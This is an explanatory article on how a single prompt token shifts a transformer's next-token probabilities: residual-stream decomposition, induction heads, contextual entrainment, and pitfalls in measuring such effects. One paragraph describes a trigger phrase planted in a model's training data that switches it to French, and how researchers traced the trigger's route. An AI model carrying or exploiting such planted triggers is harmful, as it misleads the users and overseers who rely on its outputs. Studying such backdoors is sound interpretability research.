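# How one prompt token raises the probability of a later word in a transformer, and how to test the mechanism

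## How a token in the prompt can reach the output

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer ones and punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. Changing one token in the prompt shifts these probabilities, sometimes in ways that have little to do with what the prompt means. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan et al., 2025) gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. For the prompt "Greece is located on the continent of", the model gives the right answer with high probability. Putting the word "Asia" in front of the same sentence shifts its prediction towards "Asia", although the extra word carries no information about Greece.

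In this example, "Asia" in the prompt is the cue token, which an experimenter adds or changes to study its effect. "Asia" as a possible next word is the target token, whose probability the cue raises. The cue and target can also differ, as when a number in the prompt raises the probability of an animal's name. The model predicts the next word at the last position of the prompt, the answer position, which holds "of" in both versions of the example. The cue is several positions earlier, so the model has to carry information from there to the answer position.

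### From token to probability

The model first splits the text into tokens, and a word can take more than one. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Other models split it differently. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers.

The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at that position, the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each contains an attention layer, made up of 32 separate attention heads, and a feed-forward layer. Every head and every feed-forward layer computes a vector from the current state and adds it to the stream. With $x_i^{l}$ for the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $A_i^{l,h}$ for the output of head $h$ and $F_i^{l}$ for the output of the feed-forward layer, one layer does this:

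$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} A_i^{l,h} + F_i^{l}$$

Applying the rule layer after layer gives the final state at the answer position $n$ as one long sum:

$$x_n^{L} = x_n^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_n^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} F_n^{l}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the sum has 1,057 terms: the embedding of the last token, 1,024 head outputs and 32 feed-forward outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this description of a transformer. It treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component's output stays in the stream until another component cancels it, so a head can read information many layers after it was written. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) also stresses this.

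After the last layer the model rescales the state. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, $\rho$, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight $\gamma$:

$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}$$

Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $u_v$, which is its row in a matrix known as the unembedding matrix. The dot product of that vector with the normalised state is the token's logit, its raw score. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, uses the same formula for the Llama-3.1 models:

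$$z_v = u_v^{\top} N(x_n^{L})$$

The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The softmax denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so a target token's probability can rise without any change in its own logit if the logits of other tokens fall.

A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, and this makes the mechanism open to study. Writing $\tilde u_v$ for the output vector with the weights $\gamma$ multiplied in, the logit becomes

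$$z_v = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\tilde u_v^{\top} x_n^{0} + \sum_{l,h} \tilde u_v^{\top} A_n^{l,h} + \sum_{l} \tilde u_v^{\top} F_n^{l}\Big)$$

and every component has a share of it. The factor $\rho$ spoils the picture a little, because it depends on the whole state: a component that adds a large vector in some irrelevant direction shrinks the shares of all the others. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the sum without it, and explain that normalisation behaves as a linear map so long as one holds the scale constant. That is a reasonable approximation when two prompts give states of similar size, and a poor one otherwise.

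### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

An attention head moves information between positions. Leaving out the normalisation that each layer applies to its input, and the way the model encodes positions, head $h$ computes

$$A_i^{h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, x_j, \qquad a_{ij}^{h} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{h}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

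where $d_h$ is the size of the small vectors that the head works with internally. The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. It compares the state at the receiving position $i$ with the state at each source position $j$, and so settles how much weight each source gets. The matrix $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output weights, and it settles what the head writes into the stream once it has given a source some weight. Where a head looks and what it copies are therefore separate functions, which researchers call the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

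In very small models with only one attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found a mistake that shows the separation. One head helps to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". From either "in" or "at", it attends back to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit receives only the state at "keep" and has no access to the later "in" or "at", so the head also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

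The formula implies that a cue token can influence a head's output in more than one way. The most direct is through the cue's own term in the sum, $a_{nj} W_{OV} x_j$, whose dot product with a target's output vector gives the head's contribution from the cue's position to the target's logit. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits head contributions by source token in this way. Attention weights also sum to one, so an added token takes weight away from the others. If a head spreads its attention evenly over seven tokens, each gets about 14.3%. An eighth token with an equal score cuts that to 12.5%, and the head's contribution from "Greece" shrinks in proportion. A cue can therefore lower the right answer's logit even if the head copies nothing useful from it. In deeper layers, the cue may already have altered the states of the tokens between it and position $n$, and with them the keys and values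 that later heads use, so the term for position $j$ no longer measures only the influence of the token at that position.

Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. In the basic form that Ferrando and colleagues describe, the layer consists of many neurons, each with an input vector $k_m$ and an output vector $v_m$:

$$F(x) = \sum_m g(k_m^{\top} x)\, v_m$$

When the state matches the input vector, the nonlinear function $g$ returns a large number and the layer adds a large multiple of $v_m$ to the stream. A feed-forward layer at the cue's position can thus add related facts to the cue's state before any attention head moves that information to later positions. At the answer position, a feed-forward layer can respond to the combination of a cue and a question.

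### Why an earlier token needs attention

The sum in the attention formula runs only over $j \le i$, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. This causal mask makes the answer position the only one with access to the whole prompt. The other operations (embedding, feed-forward layers, normalisation, output vectors) each act on a single position, so only attention moves information between positions.

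An earlier token can therefore affect the prediction only through attention. If we were to set the output of every attention head at the answer position to zero, the state there would start as the embedding of "of", and the feed-forward layers would transform it using only that state. The model would then give exactly the same prediction with or without "Asia" in front. The cue's influence may travel in several steps, for example from "Asia" to "continent" in one layer and from "continent" to "of" in a later one, but the last step always goes through a head at the answer position.

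Ferrando and colleagues spell out the possible routes for a stripped-down model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no feed-forward layers. With the attention weights left out of the notation, the logits are

$$W_U x + W_U W_{OV}^{1} x + W_U W_{OV}^{2} x + W_U W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1} x$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix of all output vectors. The two middle terms are routes through one head, and the last is a route through both in turn. The term $W_U x$ is the direct path, from embedding to output vectors without any head. Only the last token of the prompt has a direct path to the answer, because its embedding is the one that starts the stream at the answer position.

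The direct path can express only what usually follows a given word, such as "Obama" after "Barack" (Elhage and colleagues). In trained models of ordinary depth, the last token's own influence is richer than this product of two matrices. Chang and Bergen (2025) showed this in *Bigram Subnetworks* by searching for the smallest set of a model's weights that could reproduce predictions from the current token alone when all other weights were set to zero. In Pythia 1B, an open research model, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to reach a correlation of 0.959 with the true word-pair statistics, and the largest share of these weights was in the first feed-forward layer. The full model's token-by-token losses still correlated with those statistics at 0.632, so the last token alone accounts for a good part of an ordinary prediction.

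If the cue is the last token of the prompt, the target's probability may rise only because the target often follows the cue in text. The "Asia" example avoids this problem because both prompts end in "of", so the direct path starts from the same vector in each.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a complete route in Gaperon-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model switches from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase that its developers planted in the training data. The team used activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with the matching state from another, and found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 carry information about the phrase to the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, so a search for one responsible head would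 have missed most of it. The signal then stays in the residual stream for more than twenty layers, until the final feed-forward layer, which supplies about 63% of the effect, turns it into higher logits for French words.

Some recent models also move information between positions without attention. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model in which three of every four layers replace attention with a recurrence, which updates a fixed-size summary of the text so far at each token, and short convolutions that mix neighbouring positions. The model also has a layer that fetches a stored vector for the last few tokens taken together. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a design of this type, in which a cue one or two tokens before the end can reach the answer position by lookup. Some designs also change the residual sum.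 The Qwen model widens the residual stream to four branches, and the scheme that *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on replaces the plain sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs. In all these designs a position still depends only on itself and earlier positions, but an analysis that inspects only attention heads would miss some of the routes.

### Four candidate mechanisms

The architecture fixes the routes, and leaves open what travels along them. Four explanations are available when a cue token raises a target.

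In copying, heads attend to the cue and write a vector that favours the cue token itself, so "Asia" in the prompt makes "Asia" more likely in the answer. Niu and colleagues found that even a random word in the prompt becomes more likely this way, and call the effect contextual entrainment. In association, the cue raises the probability of a different token that training has linked to it. In one of the small models of Elhage and colleagues, "Israel" earlier in the text makes "nes" more likely after "K", as the start of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. In a change of task state, the cue alters which task the model is in effect carrying out, so a whole class of answers becomes more likely. After "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B ranks "love" and "football" high, but adding a sentence about Russian in Russia before the prompt shifts the top predictions to "Spanish" and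 related tokens. With similar output vectors, the target becomes more likely because its output vector points partly in the same direction as that of another token the cue has raised. Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose this explanation for "owl" and "087" in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the state has only thousands of dimensions, so the output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another.

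These explanations are compatible. Putting "Asia" before the question about Greece could raise the probability of "Asia" by copying and also make continents in general more likely as answers. A result from Niu and colleagues fits such a mixture. When the added context was a fact of the same kind as the question, the logit of the wrong word from the context rose by 4.08 on average in Llama-3.1-8B. The logit of the correct answer also rose, by 0.75, which copying the context word does not explain.

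Similar output vectors differ in kind from the other three candidates. The output vectors are fixed weights, the same for every prompt. If $\Delta s$ is the change that the cue makes to the normalised final state, the change in any token's logit is

$$\Delta z_v = u_v^{\top} \Delta s$$

and if $\Delta s$ is zero, no logit moves, however closely two output vectors align. Similarity between "owl" and "087" can spread a change from one token to the other, but copying, association or a new task state has to produce the change first. For the number prompts the simplest full account would be a chain, in which "087" in the prompt raises "087" by copying and "owl" rises along with it. Whether this happens is an empirical matter, and a measurement of the output vectors alone cannot decide it. Velmurugan measured the two things separately in Llama-3.1 models and found that they can come apart. In the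 70-billion-parameter model the similarity of output vectors predicted the animal scores less well than in the 8-billion one, while the state at the answer position gained control of the answer at an earlier relative depth.

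## Measuring how much one token shifts a probability

All four candidate mechanisms predict that the cue raises the target's probability, so a test of any of them starts by measuring the rise. The measurement compares the model's output on two prompts, one with the cue and one without. An experimenter has to choose the second prompt, decide which spellings count as the target, pick a scale for the difference, and work out how many independent observations the data contain. These choices affect the size of the result and can reverse its sign.

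### The comparison prompt

The simplest baseline is the same prompt without the cue. Niu and colleagues made this comparison with the sentence about Greece, with and without "Asia" in front. But deleting a word also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of every later token. A rise over this baseline therefore combines the effect of that particular word with the effect of having any word there.

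Comparing the cue with neutral filler in the same place removes part of the problem, and comparing it with a matched cue removes more. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) describes the matched design for BERT, a model that fills in blanks. The sentence "I want to become a ___" follows either "airplane" or "table", so that only the cue word differs, and the measure is how much more probable "pilot" is after "airplane". In a model that reads left to right, the two cues should also have the same number of tokens, or the words after them will sit at different positions.

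A matched cue can itself change the target's probability. If "table" makes "pilot" less likely, the comparison exaggerates the effect of "airplane", and only a run with no cue would reveal this. Running several baselines is therefore worthwhile, as Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) did with seven open models in *Patterns of Priming in Production*. They tested whether a sentence like "The woman gave the man the book" makes a model more likely to use the same construction when it completes "The student sent the". One baseline had no earlier sentence, another had a sentence with neither construction, and the hardest had the rival construction, "gave the book to the man". Completions with the tested construction were more frequent after a sentence that used it than in any baseline, so the rise did not come merely from having an earlier sentence.

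The right baseline depends on which part of the prompt is thought to raise the probability. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) put "you love" and a number in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's message, and asked the model for its favourite animal. Their baseline was an empty system prompt, so a rise in the probability of "owls" could come from the number, the word "love", or the presence of any instruction. They propose "the number is n" as a control without the preference, but did not run it. Keeping "you love" and substituting other numbers would isolate the effect of the number.

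### Which spellings count

A word corresponds to several tokens in the vocabulary, because it can appear with or without a leading space and capitalised or not. A cue can shift probability between these tokens without making the word as a whole more likely. For example, a capitalised cue might favour the capitalised spelling of the target, and a score based only on that spelling would rise.

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) adds up four forms, lower-case and capitalised, each with and without a leading space. It takes the first token of each and counts a shared token once. This is cheap, but a first token can also begin a different word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, adds a term for the word ending where it should. With $V$ for the set of spellings and $t(v)$ for the token sequence of spelling $v$, the probability that the answer's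 first word is the target is

$$P = \sum_{v \in V} p(t(v) \mid \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{end} \mid \text{prompt}, t(v))$$

where "end" means that the next token does not start with a letter or digit. "Paris" then counts and "Parisian" does not. The terms describe separate events, so the sum can never exceed one. The first version of Rana's paper added overlapping spellings and had to clip the total at one.

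The end of a word needs its own term because most vocabularies attach a space to the start of a word, so the token " car" could be the whole word or the start of a longer one. Suppose " car" has probability 0.8 and "pet" follows it half the time. Multiplying token probabilities gives 0.8 for "car" and 0.4 for "carpet", which add up to 1.2. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that this can happen in general. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) derives a correction, which multiplies the product by the probability that a new word begins after the target and divides it by the probability that a new word begins before it. If "pet" is the only continuation of " car" within a word, the correction lowers the probability of "car" to 0.4. When Pimentel and Meister reran two earlier linguistic analyses with the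 correct formula, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions did not change.

This calculation still counts only the standard way of splitting a string into tokens. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the string's length, so *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) estimates the total probability across them by sampling. The standard split is usually enough for a cue experiment, because the omitted splits bias the comparison only if the cue changes their share of that total.

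### Logits, logit differences and probabilities

If a cue adds 2 to the target's logit and leaves all other logits unchanged, the target's odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. A probability of 0.5 becomes about 0.88, but a probability of 0.0001 becomes only about 0.00074, a change too small to notice when reading the model's answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

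A token's probability can also rise when its logit stays the same. If three tokens have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a cue cuts the first token's weight $e^{z}$ to a quarter without changing the other two logits, the weights are then in the proportions 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum of 0.4 gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the second and third tokens are two and a half times as likely as before.

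One formula covers both cases. If the cue changes each logit by $\Delta z_w$, the target's probability changes by the factor

$$\frac{p'_v}{p_v} = \frac{e^{\Delta z_v}}{\sum_w p_w\, e^{\Delta z_w}}$$

The numerator is the cue's effect on the target. The denominator is the average of its effects on all tokens, weighted by their original probabilities, so a change to the leading answer dominates it. In the second example, the denominator is $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4$, so the target's probability is multiplied by $1/0.4 = 2.5$. The table gives the same changes on four scales.

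| Change to the logits | Target's probability | Target's logit | Logit difference from a rival | Ratio | Absolute rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target up by 2 | 0.0001 to 0.00074 | +2 | +2 | 7.4 | 0.00064 |
| Target up by 2 | 0.5 to 0.88 | +2 | +2 | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| Leading rival down by 1.39 | 0.1 to 0.25 | 0 | +1.39 | 2.5 | 0.15 |

Only the target's own logit distinguishes the last row from the others. However, raw logits have no natural zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A cue that raised every logit in the vocabulary by 3 would raise the target's logit by 3 without affecting the output probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest centring the logits on a mean of zero, which removes a shift common to all tokens but not one that the target shares with a few hundred related words.

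A logit difference cancels any change shared by the two tokens being compared, which can reverse the ranking of two cues. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the logits of the correct answer and of a wrong word from the context in Cerebras-GPT 13B, an open model. When the context was a related fact, such as "The capital of France is Paris" before a question about Germany's capital, the wrong word's logit rose by 3.90 on average and the correct answer's by 3.34, so the difference moved by only 0.55. When the context was a single random word, that word's logit rose by 1.97 and the correct answer's fell by 0.21, which moved the difference by 2.18. The related fact is therefore about twice as strong a cue as the random word when measured by the wrong word's logit alone, but only about a quarter as strong when measured by the logit difference. Both results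 would be consistent with the related fact raising the logits of a whole class of answers and the random word raising mainly its own. On average, the correct answer stays ahead of the wrong word by 4.37 logits after a related fact and by 8.24 after a random word.

Logit differences can also mislead. A disturbance that merely damages the model tends to flatten its predictions, which lowers the leading token's logit relative to the target's. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but for this reason they still advise looking at the two logits separately. Log-probabilities barely change when the probability is already close to 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the log-probability, while the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by 2.3. Rank and accuracy do not change until a token crosses a threshold.

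Work on mechanisms should report the logits of the target and of a named competitor, each before and after the cue. These logits are close to the sums that the components build up, and they show which of the two changed. The logit difference suits a question about a choice between two answers, such as "Asia" or "Europe". Any claim about behaviour needs the probabilities before and after the cue, since they determine how often the model will produce the word. Saying that a cue made a word a hundred times more likely means little without the starting probability. Niu and colleagues found that words from the context typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 and rose by a factor of 10 to 100, so many of them remained improbable.

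### Ratios and rare tokens

Measuring a rise as a ratio instead of an absolute difference can reverse a comparison. In the experiment by Pucci and colleagues, the models used "gave the book to the man" more often than "gave the man the book" to begin with. The more common construction showed the larger absolute increase, while the less common one showed the larger relative increase. Both results follow from the arithmetic of the first example if the cue affects the two constructions similarly.

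Chauhan and Shah faced a harder version of this problem when they measured 56 animal names in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each animal, let $P$ be its probability with "you love" and a number in the system prompt, and $Q$ its probability with an empty system prompt. They calculated $P/Q$ using the number that raised the animal's probability most. The ratio was above 1 for 52 of the 56 animals (93%) and ranged from 0.1 for dogs to 499.9 for eagles. Rare animals appeared to gain far more than common ones. A regression of $\log(P/Q)$ on $\log Q$ had a slope of −0.545 and an R² of 0.699, so baseline frequency accounted for about 70% of the variation.

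The trouble is that $Q$ is on both sides of this regression. If the best straight line for the cued probability is $\log P = a + b \log Q$, then subtracting $\log Q$ from both sides gives

$$\log \frac{P}{Q} = a + (b - 1)\log Q$$

If $P$ were unrelated to $Q$, $b$ would be zero and the slope would be −1. Rare animals would then seem to gain most only because their ratios divide by a smaller $Q$. Chauhan and Shah conclude that the apparent frequency bias is largely an artefact of this division. When they replace the ratio with the absolute lift, $P - Q$, R² falls to 0.093 and the slope is indistinguishable from zero.

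Their numbers do not quite support that conclusion. A slope of −0.545 implies that $b$ is 0.455, and the reported R² implies that $\log Q$ explains about 62% of the variation in $\log P$, so $P$ is far from independent of $Q$. If the cue added the same amount to every animal's logit, $b$ would be close to 1 for rare tokens and the slope close to zero. Chauhan and Shah also make this point and add that a negative slope would then reflect a real bias towards rare tokens. The regression cannot distinguish the two readings. It would also give a negative slope if some animals happened to score unusually low under the one baseline prompt and returned to their usual level under any other.

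Absolute lift shrinks effects on rare tokens, so a flat line in a regression on lift is compatible with a strong bias towards them. For a small $Q$ and a logit shift of $c$, the lift is roughly $Q(e^c - 1)$, which is proportional to $Q$. Suppose one animal starts at 0.000001 and the cue adds 6 to its logit. Its probability rises about 400-fold, and its lift is 0.0004. Another animal that starts at 0.01 and gains only 0.04 in logit has the same lift, although the cue moved the first animal's logit 150 times as far. Chauhan and Shah also tried the change in log-odds, which is closer to the logit shift, and R² stayed at 0.702. They attribute this to the same circularity, as log-odds and log-probabilities almost coincide when probabilities are small.

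A better remedy is to keep the logarithmic scale but measure the baseline with two differently worded neutral prompts, using one measurement in the ratio and the other as the predictor. The quirks of a single baseline prompt then no longer affect both the ratio and the predictor, so any remaining slope is more likely to be real.

Chauhan and Shah count 41 of 56 animals (73%) as affected when they use absolute lift, $P - Q$, compared with 93% when they use the ratio $P/Q$. The change of measure alone cannot explain the gap, because $P/Q$ is above 1 exactly when $P - Q$ is above 0. Something else must differ between the two counts, such as the numbers tested or the minimum lift required, but they don't explain the difference. Picking the best number for each animal also inflates both counts. If each of five numbers had an independent 50% chance of raising an animal's probability, at least one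 would raise it 97% of the time. A fair count would choose each animal's number on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

### Targets of several tokens

Many targets take more than one token, and the model then assigns probability step by step. For a target $y = (y_1, \dots, y_k)$ after prompt $x$, the exact score is the sum

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

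in which each term takes the prompt and the target's earlier tokens as given. The effect of a cue is the difference between this score with and without it. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to whole sentences. They ask how much more likely a model is to write "Paris is part of France." in answer to a question about Tokyo when the prompt already contains that sentence. They divide the score by the number of tokens, which is harmless here because the sentence is the same in both runs. Division changes the size of the effect and leaves its sign alone.

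Averaging scores per token can distort a correlation that combines targets of different lengths. Velmurugan tested whether numbers that become more likely after a prompt about loving an animal also make that animal more likely, a link found in Llama models that use one token per number. The test covered all number strings of one to three digits in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which split numbers into single digits. The correlations in the two models were −0.098 and −0.162 with exact sums, but +0.097 and +0.233 with per-token averages. When Velmurugan standardised both scores among strings with the same number of digits, the correlations were −0.049 and −0.032.

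An invented case shows how averaging can turn the sign round. Let the first digit of every number have a log-probability of −6 and each later digit −2. A one-digit number then scores −6 by either method. A three-digit number scores −10 as a sum and −3.3 as an average, so it ranks below the one-digit number on the first scale and above it on the second. If three-digit numbers in the prompt also happen to raise the animal's score a little, the sum gives a negative correlation and the average a positive one, even if no link exists among numbers of the same width. Velmurugan explains the result with the law of total covariance:

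$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}_w[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y \mid w)] + \operatorname{Cov}_w(\mathbb{E}[X \mid w], \mathbb{E}[Y \mid w])$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the two scores and $w$ is the width. The first term is the relationship between the scores within groups of equal width, and the second comes from differences between the groups. Per-token averaging changed the second term enough to outweigh the first.

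The safest design uses targets of one length. For the 1,000 three-digit strings alone, exact scores gave correlations of −0.050 and −0.048, and only the second correlation's 95% interval excludes zero. Scoring just the first digit gave +0.024 and +0.021, so that shortcut does not reproduce the exact result either.

### What counts as one observation

Rana drew 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 2,500 prompts, 40,000 in all, to measure how often the model used a word it had been told to avoid. Answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so they carry less information about the average rate than independent answers would. If any two answers to a prompt correlate at 0.5, the 16 give as much information as $16/(1 + 15 \times 0.5)$, or about 1.9, independent answers, and all 40,000 give as much as about 4,700. Rana therefore computed confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.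 The first version of the paper resampled individual answers, which makes the intervals too narrow when answers to a prompt agree.

Combinations of facts create the same difficulty. Niu and colleagues paired each question with contexts built from other facts, up to 100,000 combinations per relation, and tested the shifts with paired t-tests. Pairing is sound because it compares each question with itself. But 317 facts are enough to produce 100,000 ordered pairs, and each fact recurs in hundreds of them. The rises they found are large enough to be clearly real, but the very small p-values exaggerate the precision. Resampling facts, or whole relations, would give more accurate intervals.

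When an experiment combines every item of one kind with every item of another, both kinds need resampling. In an experiment that combined 18 animals with 128 pairs of numbers, Velmurugan resampled the animals and the number pairs together 20,000 times. This matters because an unusual animal affects 128 measurements and an unusual pair affects 18. The resulting intervals describe variation among the chosen animals and numbers, but a different model could still behave differently.

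Numerical error also limits how small a shift is worth interpreting. Rana ran the same prompts in different batches using bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and the next-token probabilities differed by a median of 0.003 and by as much as 0.18. Running both prompts of each comparison in 32-bit precision avoids most of this error.

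## Copying: a token raises its own probability

Copying is the simplest of the four candidate mechanisms, because the cue and the target are the same word. Researchers have traced one form of it step by step. In this form, attention heads continue a sequence that has begun to repeat. Contextual entrainment raises the probability of words simply because they appeared earlier, and its mechanism is less clear. Some heads counteract copying by lowering the logit of a word that the model is about to repeat.

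### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If a prompt contains the tokens [A][B] and later [A] again, the head raises the logit of [B]. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the steps on the sequence "a b c a b", where the pattern predicts "c":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head looks one step back from every position and records there which token it found. The position that holds "c" now also carries the information "preceded by b".
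2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "b" compares its query with the keys of all earlier positions. The best match is the position marked "preceded by b", so the head attends to "c".
3. The head's OV circuit copies "c" into the final state, which raises the logit of "c".

The attention formula shows why this works. Let $e_b$ and $e_c$ be the vectors for the two tokens, and let $P$ be the matrix with which the previous-token head writes. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the state at "c" is $e_c + P e_b$, and the induction head's score for that position is

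$$e_b^{\top} W_{QK}\,(e_c + P e_b) = e_b^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_c + e_b^{\top} W_{QK} P\, e_b$$

Training makes the last term large whenever the token at the answer position is the same as the token before the source position, regardless of what the tokens mean. The first term, which compares "b" with "c", can stay small.

The circuit needs two attention layers because [B] and the second [A] have no information in common until a first layer has moved the identity of [A] into the position of [B] (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). The two parts form together during training. In a small model that *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) tracked, no head showed either behaviour at step 120. By step 200 the loss had dropped, the first layer contained previous-token heads, and the second contained induction heads. Larger models have more complicated versions of the circuit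 (survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

Copying doesn't depend on meaning, so random tokens make a good test. *What Survives the Reset* describes a test in which a model reads 128 random tokens twice in a row, for 16 different sequences. During the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token the first time. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention to that position, and a score above 0.3 counts as induction. Copying also requires the head to make the attended token more likely, so *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures both prefix matching and how much each head raises the logit of the token it attends to. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 7 of 1,024 heads were in the top 5% on both scores. That count depends on the cut-off, and about 2.6 heads would be in both groups by chance if the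 scores were unrelated.

The same experiment tested ten "opinion heads" in that model, which respond when a user's message names an answer. None passed both tests, and all ten had copying scores no different from those of ordinary heads. A cue can therefore name the target and raise its probability through heads that do not copy tokens in general.

### Contextual entrainment

An induction head needs a trigger. In "Asia Greece is located on the continent of", the final "of" has no earlier "of" to match, so the circuit has no reason to attend to "Asia". The probability of "Asia" rises anyway. Niu and colleagues took this as evidence of a separate phenomenon and tested it with four types of context. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the contexts were:

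- a related fact ("On the inside, bananas are white.")
- an irrelevant fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa.")
- a single random word ("Promotion")
- a counterfactual statement ("On the inside, bananas are green.")

The word from the context became more likely with every type and in all five models. The random word is the most informative case, because neither grammar nor knowledge makes "Promotion" a likely answer.

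| Model | Average rise in the random word's logit | Average probability, without and with the word in the prompt | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.44 | 0.00018 to 0.0023 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.89 | 0.00043 to 0.0055 | 13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.91 | 0.00036 to 0.0097 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.01 | 0.00034 to 0.0035 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.33 | 0.000035 to 0.0036 | 100 |

Even after these rises, the random word's average probability is below 1% in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer's logit fell by 1.17 in the same prompts, so the rise was not common to all tokens. However, the comparison prompt had no context, and a prompt with a different random word in front would be a stricter baseline.

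Meaning still affects the size of the rise. When the question was about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia". Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment has a mechanical origin and that semantic factors modulate it. When the context is a full sentence, the prompt often ends with the same word that came before the measured word in the context. For example, "are" comes before "white" in the sentence about bananas and also ends the question about mangoes, so an induction head could raise the probability of "white". Only the random-word prompts are designed to exclude induction. The larger rises after full sentences may therefore combine entrainment, induction and association.

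### Finding the heads with a learned mask

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads behind the effect. Testing heads one at a time would miss heads that work together, and 1,024 heads have $2^{1024}$ possible subsets. They therefore learned which heads to switch off by gradient descent. Each head $h$ gets an adjustable score $\alpha_h$, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability of setting the head's output to zero. Random noise and a threshold turn that probability into an on-or-off choice in each forward pass, while the gradients flow through the smooth version. The search minimises

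$$\mathcal{L} = z_{\text{distractor}} - z_{\text{correct}} + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h}\sigma(\alpha_h)$$

where the distractor is the wrong word from the context and $|H|$ is the number of heads. The last term keeps the set small. The model's own weights do not change.

For questions about capital cities, the search on Llama-3.1-8B selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The next table gives averages over test questions that the search had not used.

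| | Intact, no context | Intact, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distractor | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Logit difference | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Mean rank of the distractor | 1756.7 | 37.5 | 1707.3 | 1289.6 |

With the heads off, the distractor's mean rank goes from 37.5 to 1289.6, most of the way back to its value without context. The logit difference goes further than that. The context had lowered it by 10.76 − 7.69 = 3.07, and switching off the heads raised it by 13.20 − 7.69 = 5.51. The ratio of the two is the recovery:

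$$R = \frac{13.20 - 7.69}{10.76 - 7.69} \approx 1.8$$
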